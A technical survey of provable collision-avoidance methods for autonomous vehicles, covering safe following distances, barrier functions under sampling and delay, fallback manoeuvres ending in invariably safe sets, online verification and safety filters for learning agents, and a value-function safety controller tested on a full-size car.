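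$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\text{ego}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{lead}}} \,\right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car (the ego vehicle), $v_f$ is the speed of the car in front, and $\rho$ is the response time. The ego vehicle may be speeding up when the other driver brakes, so the formula allows for acceleration of up to $a$ until it responds. It then brakes at $b_{\text{ego}}$ or harder. The car in front brakes at no more than $b_{\text{lead}}$.

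The first two terms give the distance the ego vehicle covers before it responds. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the stopping distance of the car in front. The brackets with a plus sign replace a negative result with zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, with $a = 3$, $b_{\text{ego}} = 4$ and $b_{\text{lead}} = 8$ m/s².

| Response time | Ego vehicle before responding | Ego vehicle while braking | Car in front | Safe gap |
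|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 31.5 m | 136.1 m | 56.3 m | about 111 m |
| 0.1 s | 3.0 m | 114.8 m | 56.3 m | about 62 m |
| None | 0 m | 112.5 m | 56.3 m | about 56 m |

A response time of one second adds 55 metres to the gap, though the car covers only 31.5 metres in that second. The rest is almost 24 metres of extra braking distance, because the car may have sped up by 3 m/s. Cutting the response time from a second to a tenth of a second shortens the gap by about 50 metres, and removing the last tenth would shorten it by only five more.

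The remaining 56 metres come entirely from the difference in braking, so a faster computer cannot remove them. Better brakes would help the ego vehicle more than an instant response, because if it could rely on braking at 8 m/s² too, it would need a gap of only 43 metres even with a response time of one second.

The formula can fail when the ego vehicle brakes harder than the car in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that the gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped, but their proof assumes that the ego vehicle brakes less hard. If it brakes at 8 m/s² and the car in front at 4, with both cars again at 30 m/s, a one-second response time and no acceleration, the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the ego vehicle closes in by four metres before it slows to the other car's speed, so it would hit that car if the initial gap were less than four metres.

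A slow controller can also be safe if it leaves enough room. In *Safe and efficient collision avoidance control for autonomous vehicles*, Wang, Li and Sifakis (2020) require a vehicle in a one-way lane to always be able to brake within the free distance ahead. It may speed up only if it could still stop in time from the higher speed. For example, a car at 20 m/s with 50 metres free ahead could accelerate at 3 m/s² to about 22.6 m/s and then just stop in time by braking at 8 m/s². They prove that controllers built on this rule are safe whatever the size of their steps, as long as the obstacles are stationary or moving in the same direction as the vehicle. Finer steps make better use of the road, so with such a controller, a faster loop allows shorter gaps and higher speeds at the same level of safety.

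### What must hold between two updates

A controller that is safe at each update can still let the vehicle collide, because the controls stay fixed between updates. Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 m/s and needs 25 metres to stop, so a safety controller makes it brake once it is 25 metres away. If the controller checks every tenth of a second, it may measure 26 metres at one check, do nothing, and measure 24 at the next, when it is too late to stop. To be safe, it has to intervene at 27 metres, or at almost 28 if the planner could be accelerating the car at 3 m/s² between checks.

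Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, generalises this margin to any avoid set $\mathcal{A}$. The safety controller takes over in every state from which the vehicle could enter $\mathcal{A}$ before the next update, $\Delta t$ seconds later:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\Delta t} = \{\, x : \; \exists u \;\, \exists d \;\, \exists \tau \le \Delta t, \;\; x(\tau) \in \mathcal{A} \,\}$$

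The planner may choose any action $u$ for the ego vehicle until the safety controller takes over, so the calculation now has to treat $u$ as adversarial, with the same quantifier as the disturbance $d$.

Borquez simulated a small robot moving at 0.3 m/s among four round obstacles, with a planner designed to ignore them. With the original avoid set, only 5 to 11 of 100 runs had no collisions, depending on the time between updates, compared with 67 to 86 with the expanded set.

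This is a large improvement, but it falls well short of a guarantee. The expanded set ensures that the safety controller takes over in time. The controller then follows a policy that Borquez calculated for continuous updates, so holding each action for a whole step can still carry the robot into an obstacle. Oddly, the shortest interval gave the worst result, with 67 safe runs at 0.1 seconds and 86 at 0.4. Borquez suggests this is because longer steps came with larger margins. Numerical error may also have contributed, because the grid points were two centimetres apart and the robot moves only three centimetres in 0.1 seconds.

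Another approach puts the time between updates into the safety condition itself. A *control barrier function* $h(x)$ is a margin that is positive in safe states and zero at their edge. The controller may let the margin shrink, but more slowly the smaller it gets: $\dot h \ge -\lambda h$, where $\lambda$ is a constant that the engineer chooses. If this holds at every instant, $h$ never becomes negative. But a controller can check it only at its updates. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, replace it with a stricter condition, which in its simplest form is

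$$\dot h \;\ge\; \frac{e^{-\lambda \Delta t} - 1}{\Delta t}\, h + \tfrac{1}{2} M \Delta t$$

$M$ is the most that $\dot h$ can change per second while the controls stay fixed. If the condition holds at one update, the margin stays non-negative until the next.

A faster control loop lets the vehicle approach an obstacle more quickly under the same guarantee. With a margin of one metre, $\lambda = 2$ per second and $M = 4$ m/s², the continuous rule lets the margin shrink by up to 2 metres per second. The stricter rule allows 1.92 metres per second with updates every 0.02 seconds, but only 1.61 with updates every 0.1 seconds.

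Liu and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to get past a round obstacle and reach a target within five seconds, with updates every 0.1 seconds. From two of four starting directions, the ordinary barrier function let the robot cut into the obstacle. The stricter condition prevented this, but it conflicted with the deadline or the limits on the controls, and the controller ran out of permitted actions from all four directions. A relaxed version, which lets the margin shrink faster but never below zero, succeeded from all four.

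For a similar kind of controller, *Control-Aware Separating Hyperplanes for Control Barrier Functions in Planar Navigation* (2026) calculates how long the step may be. The limit simplifies to

$$\Delta t \;\le\; \frac{2}{\lambda_2 + \sqrt{\lambda_1^2 + (\lambda_1+\lambda_2)^2}}$$

The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how aggressively the robot may approach an obstacle. The longest allowed control step is 0.31 seconds when both are 2 per second, but only 0.06 seconds when both are 10 per second.

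Liu and colleagues used only stationary obstacles, but in traffic, other road users can also act between updates. The formula for the step assumes that each obstacle keeps a constant velocity until the next update. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² for 0.31 seconds ends up 38 centimetres behind where the formula expects it, so the margin has to include that distance as well.

### Acting through a delay

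More frequent updates don't help with a delay in the actuators. If the delay is $\tau$ seconds, the vehicle will carry out older commands for the next $\tau$ seconds, whatever the controller does now. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, therefore apply the safety condition to a predicted state. The controller stores the commands that have yet to take effect, calculates where they will bring the vehicle in $\tau$ seconds, and chooses an action that is safe from that state.

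In a simulation with a delay of 1.2 seconds between command and braking, the ego vehicle started at 20 m/s, 105 metres behind a car travelling at a steady 14 m/s. A controller that ignored the delay violated both the required following distance and the limit on braking. With the prediction, the commands took effect exactly as they would have without a delay. When the prediction was based on a delay of only 0.6 seconds, the controller again violated the following distance, unless it also kept an extra margin for prediction errors.

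The method works this well because the car in front never changes speed. If that car braked at 8 m/s² instead, after 1.2 seconds it would be almost six metres closer than predicted. A vehicle can predict its own motion from its commands but not what another driver will choose, so for a guarantee, the prediction has to include the other car's whole forward reachable set, which grows with the square of the delay. The RSS formula makes a similar allowance by assuming that the car in front brakes throughout the response time.

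### Running the planner and the controller at different rates

If only the low-level controller is fast, the two-layer system is safe when each layer can rely on the other. *Multi-Rate Control Design Leveraging Control Barrier Functions and Model Predictive Control Policies* (Rosolia and Ames, 2020) states this as four conditions, using a set of safe states $S_x$ and a set of tolerable errors $S_e$. The error is the difference between the vehicle's state and the plan.

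1. Between two plans, the controller keeps the vehicle in $S_x$ and within its control limits.
2. Between two plans, the controller keeps the error in $S_e$.
3. At each new plan, the planner has a permitted command for every state that the error might have led to, and all those states are safe.
4. After each new plan, the error is again in $S_e$.

The proof is by induction. If the vehicle starts a planning interval in a safe state with a tolerable error, the first two conditions keep it safe until the interval ends. The other two ensure that it starts the next interval also in a safe state with a tolerable error, so it stays safe as long as the conditions hold.

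The theorem assumes that the low-level controller acts continuously, but in the simulation it updated a thousand times a second. The theorem also assumes that the controller always has an action that satisfies both of its conditions. Rosolia and Ames note that the states in which such an action exists may be hard to compute. In traffic, those states also depend on what other road users do.

Later work relaxes parts of this scheme. In *Multi-rate Control Design under Input Constraints via Fixed-Time Barrier Functions*, Garg, Cosner and colleagues (2021) require the controller to return the vehicle periodically to a smaller set inside the safe set, each time within a fixed time. In their simulation, a controller that only converged exponentially failed.

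*Safe Hierarchical Model Predictive Control and Planning for Autonomous Systems* (Kögel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) gives the planner a choice of modes, such as slow and precise or fast and less precise. Each mode has a "contract", a bound on how far the vehicle may stray from the plan, and the planner enlarges every obstacle by that distance. It also checks the path at each controller step between two plans, since a path can be clear at both ends and still cut through an obstacle in the middle.

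A faster controller can make a provably safe plan possible without any change to the planner. *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated robot that has to get through a maze whose corridors are at least 0.75 units wide, with a planner that updates once a second. If the controller also updates once a second, the robot may stray up to 0.83 units from the plan, which leaves the planner no room. At two updates a second, the robot strays at most 0.23 units, so the planner can use a strip 0.29 units wide down the middle of the narrowest corridor.

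The proof guarantees that the robot is clear of the walls only at the planner's steps, not between them, although in the simulation it stayed clear throughout. The walls are also stationary. A low tracking error keeps the vehicle close to its plan, but that doesn't help if another driver has just made the plan unsafe.

### What speed cannot change

The friction between tyres and road limits both braking and swerving. If rain halves the grip in the obstacle example, braking to a stop takes 50 metres instead of 25, and a swerve takes 28 instead of 20. A car 24 metres from the obstacle would now hit it even if it responded instantly. In the RSS example, halving the braking of both cars doubles the gap needed with an instant response from 56 metres to about 112. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore allow different braking values for wet or icy roads.

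A fast controller can respond only to what the sensors have detected. If a jogger steps out two metres ahead of a car travelling at 5 m/s, a faster controller could prevent a collision. Braking at 8 m/s² takes just under 1.6 metres, so the car can stop in time if it responds within about 0.09 seconds. At 10 m/s, though, braking takes more than six metres, so stopping in time would require earlier detection or a lower speed.

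A quick response also can't reopen an exit that other vehicles have closed. Suppose the boxed-in car and its neighbours are all travelling at 20 m/s, with 30 metres between the car in front and the car behind. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² while the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s², that space shrinks to the boxed-in car's length, 4.5 metres, in about 2.2 seconds.

The last limit is how far ahead the fast loop predicts, because more frequent updates don't make up for a short horizon. At 20 m/s, a controller that predicts only half a second of motion doesn't predict a collision with a wall until the car is ten metres from it. The car then brakes but still hits the wall at about 15 m/s, whether the controller runs a hundred or a thousand times a second.

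## Keeping an escape manoeuvre available at every step

A planner that checks only a few seconds ahead can approve a plan that leaves the vehicle unable to stop, but if it checks much further ahead, it may find no plan at all. Engineers can avoid both problems by keeping the check short and accepting only plans that end in a state where the vehicle can stay safe from then on.

### The procedure

The vehicle always holds a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, that its software has already checked. Before each update:

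1. The planner proposes a short stretch of driving, which lasts until the following update, and a new fallback that starts where the stretch ends.
2. The software checks the stretch and the new fallback together against every behaviour in $D$.
3. If the check succeeds in time, the vehicle drives the stretch and stores the new fallback in place of the old one.
4. If the check fails or takes too long, the vehicle carries out the old fallback.

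The earlier car hit a wall because its planner looked only one second ahead. It was travelling at 20 m/s and updated its plan every half second. Under the new procedure, the plan at each update is to drive on for half a second and then brake, which takes 35 metres (10 driving on and 25 braking). The car has room for this at 50 and 40 metres from the wall, so it drives on. At 30 metres it doesn't, so it carries out the fallback it stored at 40 metres, which was to brake at this point, and stops 5 metres short of the wall.

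A slow check delays the car without making it less safe. If the check at 50 metres had taken too long, the car would have braked for half a second, slowing to 16 m/s. It would then have been 41 metres from the wall and needed only 24 metres to drive on for half a second and brake to a stop, so it could have released the brakes and continued.

### Why the guarantee has no time limit

Let $E$ be a set of states in which the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely. It contains no collisions, and from every state in it the vehicle has an action that keeps it in the set whatever the others do:

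$$E \cap C = \varnothing, \qquad \forall x \in E \;\; \exists u \;\; \forall d \in D : \; f(x,u,d) \in E$$

Every fallback has to end in $E$. The proof of persistent safety is by induction on this statement:

> $H_k$: at update $k$, the vehicle holds a fallback that avoids collision under every behaviour in $D$ and ends in $E$.

Suppose $H_k$ is true. If the new plan passes its check in time, the vehicle drives the first stretch without a collision and arrives at update $k+1$ with the new fallback, so $H_{k+1}$ is true. Otherwise, the vehicle follows the old fallback until update $k+1$. The rest of that manoeuvre still avoids collision and ends in $E$, so $H_{k+1}$ is true. If the manoeuvre is already over, the vehicle is in $E$ and has an action that keeps it there. Since $H_0$ is true when the vehicle sets off, there is never a collision.

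The proof relies on seven assumptions:

1. The vehicle has a checked fallback at the start. A parked car usually does, because it can stay parked.
2. The others stay within $D$.
3. The vehicle moves as $f$ describes, or strays from its plan by no more than the check allows for.
4. The estimate of the present state, with its margins for error, includes the true state and any road users who may be hidden.
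5. The check never passes an unsafe plan, though it may reject safe ones.
6. The vehicle can switch to the stored fallback on time, even if the planner has crashed.
7. The vehicle really can stay safe in $E$.

The proof holds however poor the planner is, even if it is a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the check and the fallback are sound. But the proof doesn't guarantee progress, since a car that rejects every plan and stays parked satisfies $H_k$ indefinitely.

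Forward reachable sets grow over time, but they stay manageable in this procedure because each check covers only one stretch and one fallback, typically a few seconds. By the next update, the sensors have measured where the other road users went, so the new sets start small again.

### Where a vehicle can stay safe indefinitely

The difficult part is finding $E$ in moving traffic. *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek and Althoff, 2018) defines invariably safe sets, which are sets of states from which a vehicle can avoid collisions for an unlimited time. The computation starts from the simple case of a vehicle standing still behind another stopped vehicle, then works backwards in time, adding the states from which the vehicle can reach the set without a collision.

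Finding every state from which the vehicle has an escape manoeuvre takes too long in most traffic, so Pek and Althoff use a smaller set. It contains the states in which the vehicle has enough room either to brake behind the car in front or to swerve into the next lane and keep a safe distance there. The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of road users.

Pek and Althoff show why the end state matters in a simulated scenario where the ego vehicle has 3.5 seconds to overtake a slow car and pull in behind a faster one. They compare two plans, one ending at 10.3 m/s and the other at 11.1 m/s and 2.7 metres further on. Both avoid collisions for the whole 3.5 seconds, but only the slower one ends in the safe set.

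A rough calculation with their figures, ignoring the bend in the road, shows why. If the car in front brakes as hard as it can from the start, it stops after 7.7 metres, so the ego vehicle's centre must stop before the 48.5-metre mark. With a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle would stop at about 46.9 metres under the slower plan. Under the faster plan it would need until the 50.9-metre mark to stop, so the cars would collide after the planner's horizon had ended.

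Computing the set and checking the end state took less than 0.3 milliseconds. To find out how many safe states their shortcut misses, Pek and Althoff also computed an outer limit, beyond which no state could be safe. The set's boundary was never more than 3.1 metres from this limit, which is less than the length of most cars. Computing the outer limit took about a second for each position along the road, which would be far too slow to do while driving.

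A fallback can be a swerve instead of a stop. In another scenario, the ego vehicle is driving at 20 m/s when a car at 13.5 m/s cuts in 12 metres ahead. If that car then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 11.4 metres, which leaves the ego vehicle 23.4 metres to stop in. It would need 25 metres even if it responded instantly. It can still swerve into the left lane if it begins within 0.15 seconds. When Pek and Althoff blocked the left lane, the only escape was the hard shoulder.

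The method can also keep two routes available. At a T-junction where the ego vehicle has not yet chosen between going straight and turning right, Pek and Althoff compute a safe set for each route and keep only the states in both.

All these sets depend on a $D$ that excludes much of what drivers can physically do. Pek and Althoff assume that other drivers don't reverse, don't move into lanes for oncoming traffic, keep a safe distance and don't accelerate while being overtaken. Without such assumptions, standing still in a lane would not be safe, because another driver could hit the stationary car.

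### Checking plans while driving

Engineers can't check every traffic situation before a vehicle goes on sale. Pek, Koschi and Althoff point out in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that there would be too many, even after grouping similar ones. *Online verification* therefore checks each plan during the drive, for the situation the vehicle is in. Althoff and Dolan had already tried this in test drives with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University, described in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014).

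The Munich group's best-known version is *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020). It adds a safety layer to an existing planner, which checks the planned trajectories and supplies fallbacks for critical situations in city traffic. It guarantees *legal safety*, which means that the vehicle never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. The vehicle may still be in an accident that somebody else causes.

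Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, replace the planner with a learning agent. The agent proposes two seconds of driving, and the safety layer replaces the proposal with the closest trajectory that avoids other road users' forward reachable sets and ends in an invariably safe set. If no such trajectory exists, the vehicle follows its previous one. If that trajectory runs out, an emergency planner brakes or accelerates as hard as possible, depending on whether the danger is in front or behind.

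Wang and Althoff tested this in simulation on recordings of German motorway traffic. In each of 2,816 scenes, they replaced one human driver with the ego vehicle. The agent trained with the safety layer never caused a collision or left the road. But in about 16 per cent of the scenes, the layer could not find a safe trajectory from the starting state, and they excluded those scenes from training. Human drivers had been in all of those states. Some of the states may have had a safe trajectory that the layer's approximations missed, but the figure suggests that the proof's first assumption often fails if a computer takes over in ordinary traffic.

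Another vehicle caused a collision in a further 11.5 per cent of scenes when the agent acted at random. The recorded cars could not react to the ego vehicle, so this figure is weak evidence of how often real drivers would hit it. A guarantee that the ego vehicle will not cause a collision does not cover these cases.

Wang and Althoff also compared their layer with an earlier filter, which assumed that the cars ahead would stay in their lanes and brake as hard as possible. This assumption, which looks like the worst case, was good enough over 0.4 seconds, but over one second it failed to account for a car that changed lanes. With longer planning horizons, the earlier filter let the ego vehicle cause collisions or leave the road more often, while the new layer never let it do either.

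The layer is still too slow. It took 473 milliseconds on average, but the planner was supposed to update every 400. On the road, an average check would have missed its deadline and the vehicle would have switched to its fallback. Wang and Althoff's software was a modular prototype, and they expect a faster implementation to help. Some planners update much more often, and Pek lists slow checks among the reasons online verification was not ready for vehicles that replan 20 times a second or more.

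In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff's software first checks a plan quickly with a coarse model that overestimates where other road users could go. If time remains before the deadline, it repeats the check with finer models. A plan that passes the coarse check is already safe, so running out of time can only cause the software to reject a plan that a finer model might have approved.

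### A planner that chooses how precisely to drive

The proof assumes that the vehicle stays close enough to its plan, which depends on the low-level controller. In the hierarchical predictive controller of Kögel and colleagues, whose planner chooses between precise and less precise modes, the layers are compatible if, at each new plan, the difference between the real state $x$ and the planned state $x_p$ lies within the limit $Z_i$ for the current mode:

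$$x - x_p \in Z_i$$

For this to continue, the controller must reduce any error in $Z_i$ enough that it is still in $Z_i$ after the next disturbance. Suppose the controller halves the error at each step and the wind then adds up to 10 centimetres. An error of 20 centimetres becomes 10 and then at most 20 again, so 20 centimetres is a valid limit. If flying faster doubles the disturbance, the limit becomes 40 centimetres. The drone needs this much clearance on both sides, so a small drone could plan a slow flight through a gap 60 centimetres wide, but not a fast one.

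Kögel and colleagues also require each plan to end in a state that the vehicle can hold, such as hovering. This lets them prove that the planner always has at least one valid plan. At the next update, it can drop the step it has just flown, add one step of hovering at the end, and keep the same mode. The resulting plan satisfies every condition, though the planner is free to find a better one.

In simulations, a drone used a planner that updated every half second and a controller that updated ten times as often. With a single mode and a horizon of 15 planning steps, the planner found no way round an obstacle, though the drone didn't hit anything. With a horizon of 30 steps it found a way round, but computing a plan took up to 60 seconds. With a fast mode and a slow, more precise one, the drone reached its goal by a direct route. The obstacles in this model are fixed regions. In traffic, hovering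 or stopping would be a valid end state only if nobody could reach the vehicle there.

### Looking ahead without a safe end state

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) tested a scheme that lacks this last condition, using one-tenth-scale model racing cars in simulation and on a real track. Twenty times a second, software computed where the car could go in the next second if it held its present controls. If that region overlapped a wall, an obstacle or another car's predicted path, a safety controller took over. It steered towards the widest gap at no more than 0.3 m/s, and stopped the car if anything came within half a metre.

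The software didn't check whether the safety controller could avoid a collision from the state in which it took over. Musau and colleagues chose not to build a formally verified safety controller and acknowledge that the car could still enter an inevitable collision state.

The safety controller had mixed results in simulation, where each setting was run five times for a minute. Without it, a controller that followed a fixed path crashed in every run in several settings; with it, that controller never crashed. A neural network that steered from camera images still crashed in up to four of five runs with the safety controller. In one setting at 0.5 m/s, a gap-following controller that had never crashed on its own crashed in all five runs once the safety controller could intervene.

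In later experiments, Musau and colleagues removed all the collisions by looking much further ahead. The safety controller then took over far more often, though they give no figures for this. It probably intervened more because the check holds the controls fixed. At 1.5 m/s, a car needs 1.5 metres of free track to hold its course for one second and 4.5 metres for three. On a winding track, requiring the longer distance rules out a lot of ordinary driving.

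The car would need less free space if it checked that a fallback was available. If it takes about a second to stop from 1.5 m/s, it travels 7.5 centimetres before the next update and 75 centimetres while braking, so with 83 centimetres free it could safely continue for one more step. The longer horizon requires more space because it treats the car as never reacting, even though the car can brake.

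Uncertainty makes the problem worse. When Musau and colleagues allowed for errors of up to 45 per cent in the car's parameters, the typical area of its forward reachable set grew about sixteenfold. The network's share of the driving fell from 80 to 38 per cent, and the safety controller did the rest. Longer horizons made the sets grow even faster.

A more recent method, by Goodall and Belardinelli, does check that an escape is available. It lets a learning agent take an action only if a backup controller could then bring the system back into a known safe set within a fixed number of steps. If not, the backup controller takes over immediately. The agent can enter states outside the safe set, as long as it can get back.

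In this version, the software learns a model of motion from experience instead of needing an exact one in advance, so the guarantee is probabilistic. Goodall and Belardinelli divide a total permitted risk among the steps, so a risk of 1 per cent over 1,000 steps allows a 0.001 per cent chance of failing to recover at each. For a guarantee without a time limit, the allowances have to shrink so that their sum stays finite. In their example, the allowance at the thousandth step is a millionth of the allowance at the first. The method had no safety violations in their simulated control tasks, but it assumes that engineers already have a backup controller and a set of states in which it works, and finding these is most of the difficulty on a busy road.

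### When a filter rejects every action

When a strict filter rejects every action a learning agent could take, a vehicle with a fallback in reserve can still follow the manoeuvre approved at the previous check.

The lane-change filter mentioned earlier works this way. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (2020), gave an agent three choices: move left, move right or continue in its lane. The software adds full braking to the end of each choice and checks that the vehicle would finish in an invariably safe state. If no choice passes, a verified cruise control takes over and keeps a safe distance from the car in front. It can do this indefinitely, so it needs no further fallback.

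Two kinds of neural network were trained on recorded motorway traffic, with and without the filter. The goal was to reach the place a human driver had reached after about 12 seconds.

| Agent in the test scenes | Caused a collision | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested without the filter | 0.8 to 1.3% | 95.0 to 97.1% |
| Trained and tested with the filter | 0% | 75.4 to 87.5% |

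The collision figures exclude crashes that others caused, such as a recorded car rear-ending the ego vehicle. The agents with the filter missed more goals. Krasowski and colleagues note that the agent was more cautious than human drivers in dense traffic, where the predictions left it little free space. Its average speed was still almost the same as the humans'.

The agents also depended on the filter. When Krasowski and colleagues switched it off after training, they crashed in 23 to 27 per cent of test scenes, far more than agents trained without a filter. They had encountered no dangerous situations in training and had not learned to avoid them. Agents trained without the filter did no worse when it was switched on for the test, and reached the goal in 87 per cent of scenes without causing a collision. Training in simulation without a filter and adding it on the road may be the better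 choice, since the agent can then avoid some collisions if the filter fails.

### Stopping is not always safe

Many fallbacks end with the vehicle at a standstill, which is dangerous in plenty of places. A train may hit a car that stops on a railway crossing. A car that stops in the outside lane of a motorway in fog is legally safe in the Munich group's sense, but the next driver may not see it in time. Wang and Althoff criticise an earlier filter for learning agents because it relied on the assumption that braking is always safe at junctions.

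The objection is right that braking can't be the fallback in every situation, but this doesn't refute the procedure, which only requires the manoeuvre to end in $E$. If $E$ excludes being stopped on a railway crossing, the software must reject any plan whose fallback ends there.

At a junction, this means switching from one fallback to another partway through. Suppose a car approaches at 10 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². The junction is 12 metres across and the car is 4.5 metres long. The car can stop before the line until it is 6.25 metres away. After that point, its fallback is to drive out the far side, which means travelling another 22.75 metres in about 2.3 seconds. Before passing the point, the software must therefore confirm that nobody can enter the car's path during those 2.3 seconds. If cross traffic can travel at up to 15 m/s, the nearest car must be at least 34 metres away. There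 must also be room to stop beyond the junction. If the software cannot confirm all of this, the car stops at the line.

In *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Bozga and Sifakis (2024) build a similar change into their driving rules. The vehicle handles a risky situation cautiously and at reduced speed, then accelerates out of it. On a motorway, cruise control or a move to the hard shoulder may be a better fallback than stopping in the lane.

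These alternatives rely more heavily on other people. Driving out of a junction is safe only if nobody runs a red light, and following at a distance is safe only if nobody cuts in too closely. Where every possible end state depends on someone else's good behaviour, $E$ is empty unless $D$ excludes the bad behaviour. (Some engineers settle for being at rest when a collision happens, which is a weaker standard.)

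### When all vehicles keep an escape

The boxed-in car had no escape because the car in front could brake while the car behind accelerated. This can't happen if the driver behind must also keep an escape manoeuvre available. Each car then keeps enough distance to stop behind the one ahead, so they can all brake at once without colliding.

Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020), in *Rules of the Road*, turn this into a protocol for autonomous vehicles. Every vehicle must always be able to brake to a stop, and may not take this ability away from another vehicle, for example by pulling in too closely in front of it. If two vehicles want conflicting lane changes, they compare token counts to decide which goes first. Cai and colleagues prove that vehicles following these rules never collide, however dense the traffic, but their proof that every vehicle reaches its destination holds only in sparse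 traffic.

Their model is much simpler than real traffic. The vehicles are all of one type, move on a grid, and know the intentions of those nearby. Bozga and Sifakis do without this coordination. They use traffic rules that give each vehicle a free space ahead, and prove that the whole system is safe if every vehicle drives safely within its own space. A separate perception module has to report the surroundings correctly.

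Both proofs hold only if everyone obeys the rules. If one driver follows too closely, the guarantee no longer holds for the car in front, and possibly for others that would have to avoid the crash. A vehicle in mixed traffic can keep its own fallback ready, but it can't make the driver behind do the same.

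## A slow planner paired with a fast safety controller

When software checks every plan before the vehicle drives it, safety depends on the slow planning layer, and the low-level controller only has to follow the plan closely. In a system that Leung and colleagues built at Stanford, the planner may instead propose trajectories that nobody has proved safe, and the controller must keep the car out of the avoid set.

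### Long-range information for a short-sighted controller

Most of the computation happens before the drive. The car carries a table of the value function $V$, which took about 70 hours to compute. $V$ is the gap that the ego vehicle can guarantee between the cars' outlines, and it is zero or less in the avoid set.

On the road, the system repeats these steps:

1. About three times a second, the planner chooses a trajectory, using a probabilistic model of how the other driver is likely to respond. It weighs distance from the other car against progress and effort, so it may accept some risk of collision.
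2. A hundred times a second, the controller looks up $V$ for the current state.
3. If $V$ is above 0.05 metres, the controller chooses the steering angle and the driving or braking force that best follow the trajectory.
4. If $V$ is 0.05 metres or less, the controller makes the same calculation but has to choose from the safety-preserving controls, which keep $V$ from falling whatever the other driver does.

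The controller's calculation covers about two seconds of driving and includes no other cars. The table supplies the missing information, because each entry already contains the result of the whole encounter from that state, with both drivers reacting at every moment. The controller therefore only has to make sure its next action doesn't lower $V$. Similarly, a chess program with a table of solved endgames can play them perfectly by looking one move ahead.

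To finish each calculation within a hundredth of a second, the controller takes some shortcuts. The set of safety-preserving controls may have a curved boundary, which the controller replaces with a straight line:

$$M \cdot u + b \ge 0$$

Here $u$ consists of the steering angle and the force, $M$ measures how much a small change in each affects the rate at which $V$ changes, and $b$ contains the remaining terms, including the effect of the worst thing the other driver could do. To allow for errors in this approximation, Leung and colleagues apply the condition to the next three control steps, though in theory one is enough. They also let the controller violate the condition for a large penalty, so that the calculation always has a solution. The condition is therefore not absolute, but a controller that returned no command would be worse.

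### Full evasion or the smallest sufficient correction

Earlier systems based on the same mathematics mostly used *switching*. When $V$ came close to zero, the controller ignored the plan and applied the action that raised $V$ fastest, which is typically an extreme one.

A simplified example shows how much gentler a correction can be. Suppose that, at the edge of the avoid set, the other driver's worst action would lower $V$ by one metre per second. Full steering away from the other car would raise it by two metres per second, and full braking by one. If $s$ and $p$ are the fractions of full steering and full braking that the ego vehicle uses, the safety-preserving controls are those with

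$$2s + p \ge 1$$

A switching controller uses $s = p = 1$, so $V$ rises at two metres per second or more. If the plan was to drive straight on at a steady speed, the smallest sufficient correction (the one with the lowest $s^2 + p^2$) is 40 per cent of full steering with 20 per cent of full braking. If the plan already included half of full steering in that direction, no correction is needed. The Stanford controller applies the same principle, but it minimises the distance from the planned trajectory and the abruptness of the controls instead of $s^2 + p^2$.

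Leung and colleagues prefer the small correction because drivers also communicate through the way their cars move. A driver who wants to merge may signal this by edging towards the next lane, and a controller that swerves away at full lock cancels the signal. Full evasion can also create new dangers, as in Wang and colleagues' example of an autonomous vehicle that stops abruptly on a motorway and causes a rear-end collision.

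The argument for switching is that it restores a margin between the car and the avoid set. The smallest correction leaves the car at the edge of that set, where a small model error or a late command can put it inside.

### Tests on a full-size car

Leung and colleagues tested the system on X1, a full-size experimental car with computer-controlled steering, throttle and brakes. In the first tests, the other car was virtual, and a person drove it with a joystick. X1's computer received the virtual car's exact position and speed. The cars started side by side and had to swap lanes, as in the motorway example, but at an average of about 8 m/s instead of 28. The person drove carelessly and swerved blindly towards X1.

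They compared three controllers: one that only tracked the plan, one that switched to full evasion, and their own. They scored safety by how far $V$ fell below zero and for how long. They scored smoothness, which they call efficiency, by the car's acceleration in any direction.

The switching controller was the safest by this measure, but it often braked heavily and swerved sharply, and in one encounter it took the car far outside its lane. The tracking controller was the smoothest, but it did not respond to the intruding car, so its safety score depended mostly on what the other driver did. Leung and colleagues' controller was almost as safe as the switching controller and almost as smooth as the tracking controller.

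In some of the faster trials, their controller also steered the car completely out of the lane in a large but smooth swerve. A real road might have a barrier there, so they compared two ways of avoiding a virtual wall in simulation. The first used a second table of the same kind, for the car and the wall. The car reacted to the wall at the last possible moment, braked almost to a standstill and then turned the wheels as far as they would go. The second included the wall in the controller's two-second calculation, and the car steered smoothly back onto the road. Leung and colleagues recommend the second method for all stationary obstacles, because the controller can plan around them in advance.

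They also tried the second method on the other car, assuming at each step that it would keep its present speed and heading. In simulation, the other car curved into the ego vehicle's lane, the predictions changed too slowly, and the two collided. With the table, the ego vehicle avoided both the other car and the wall.

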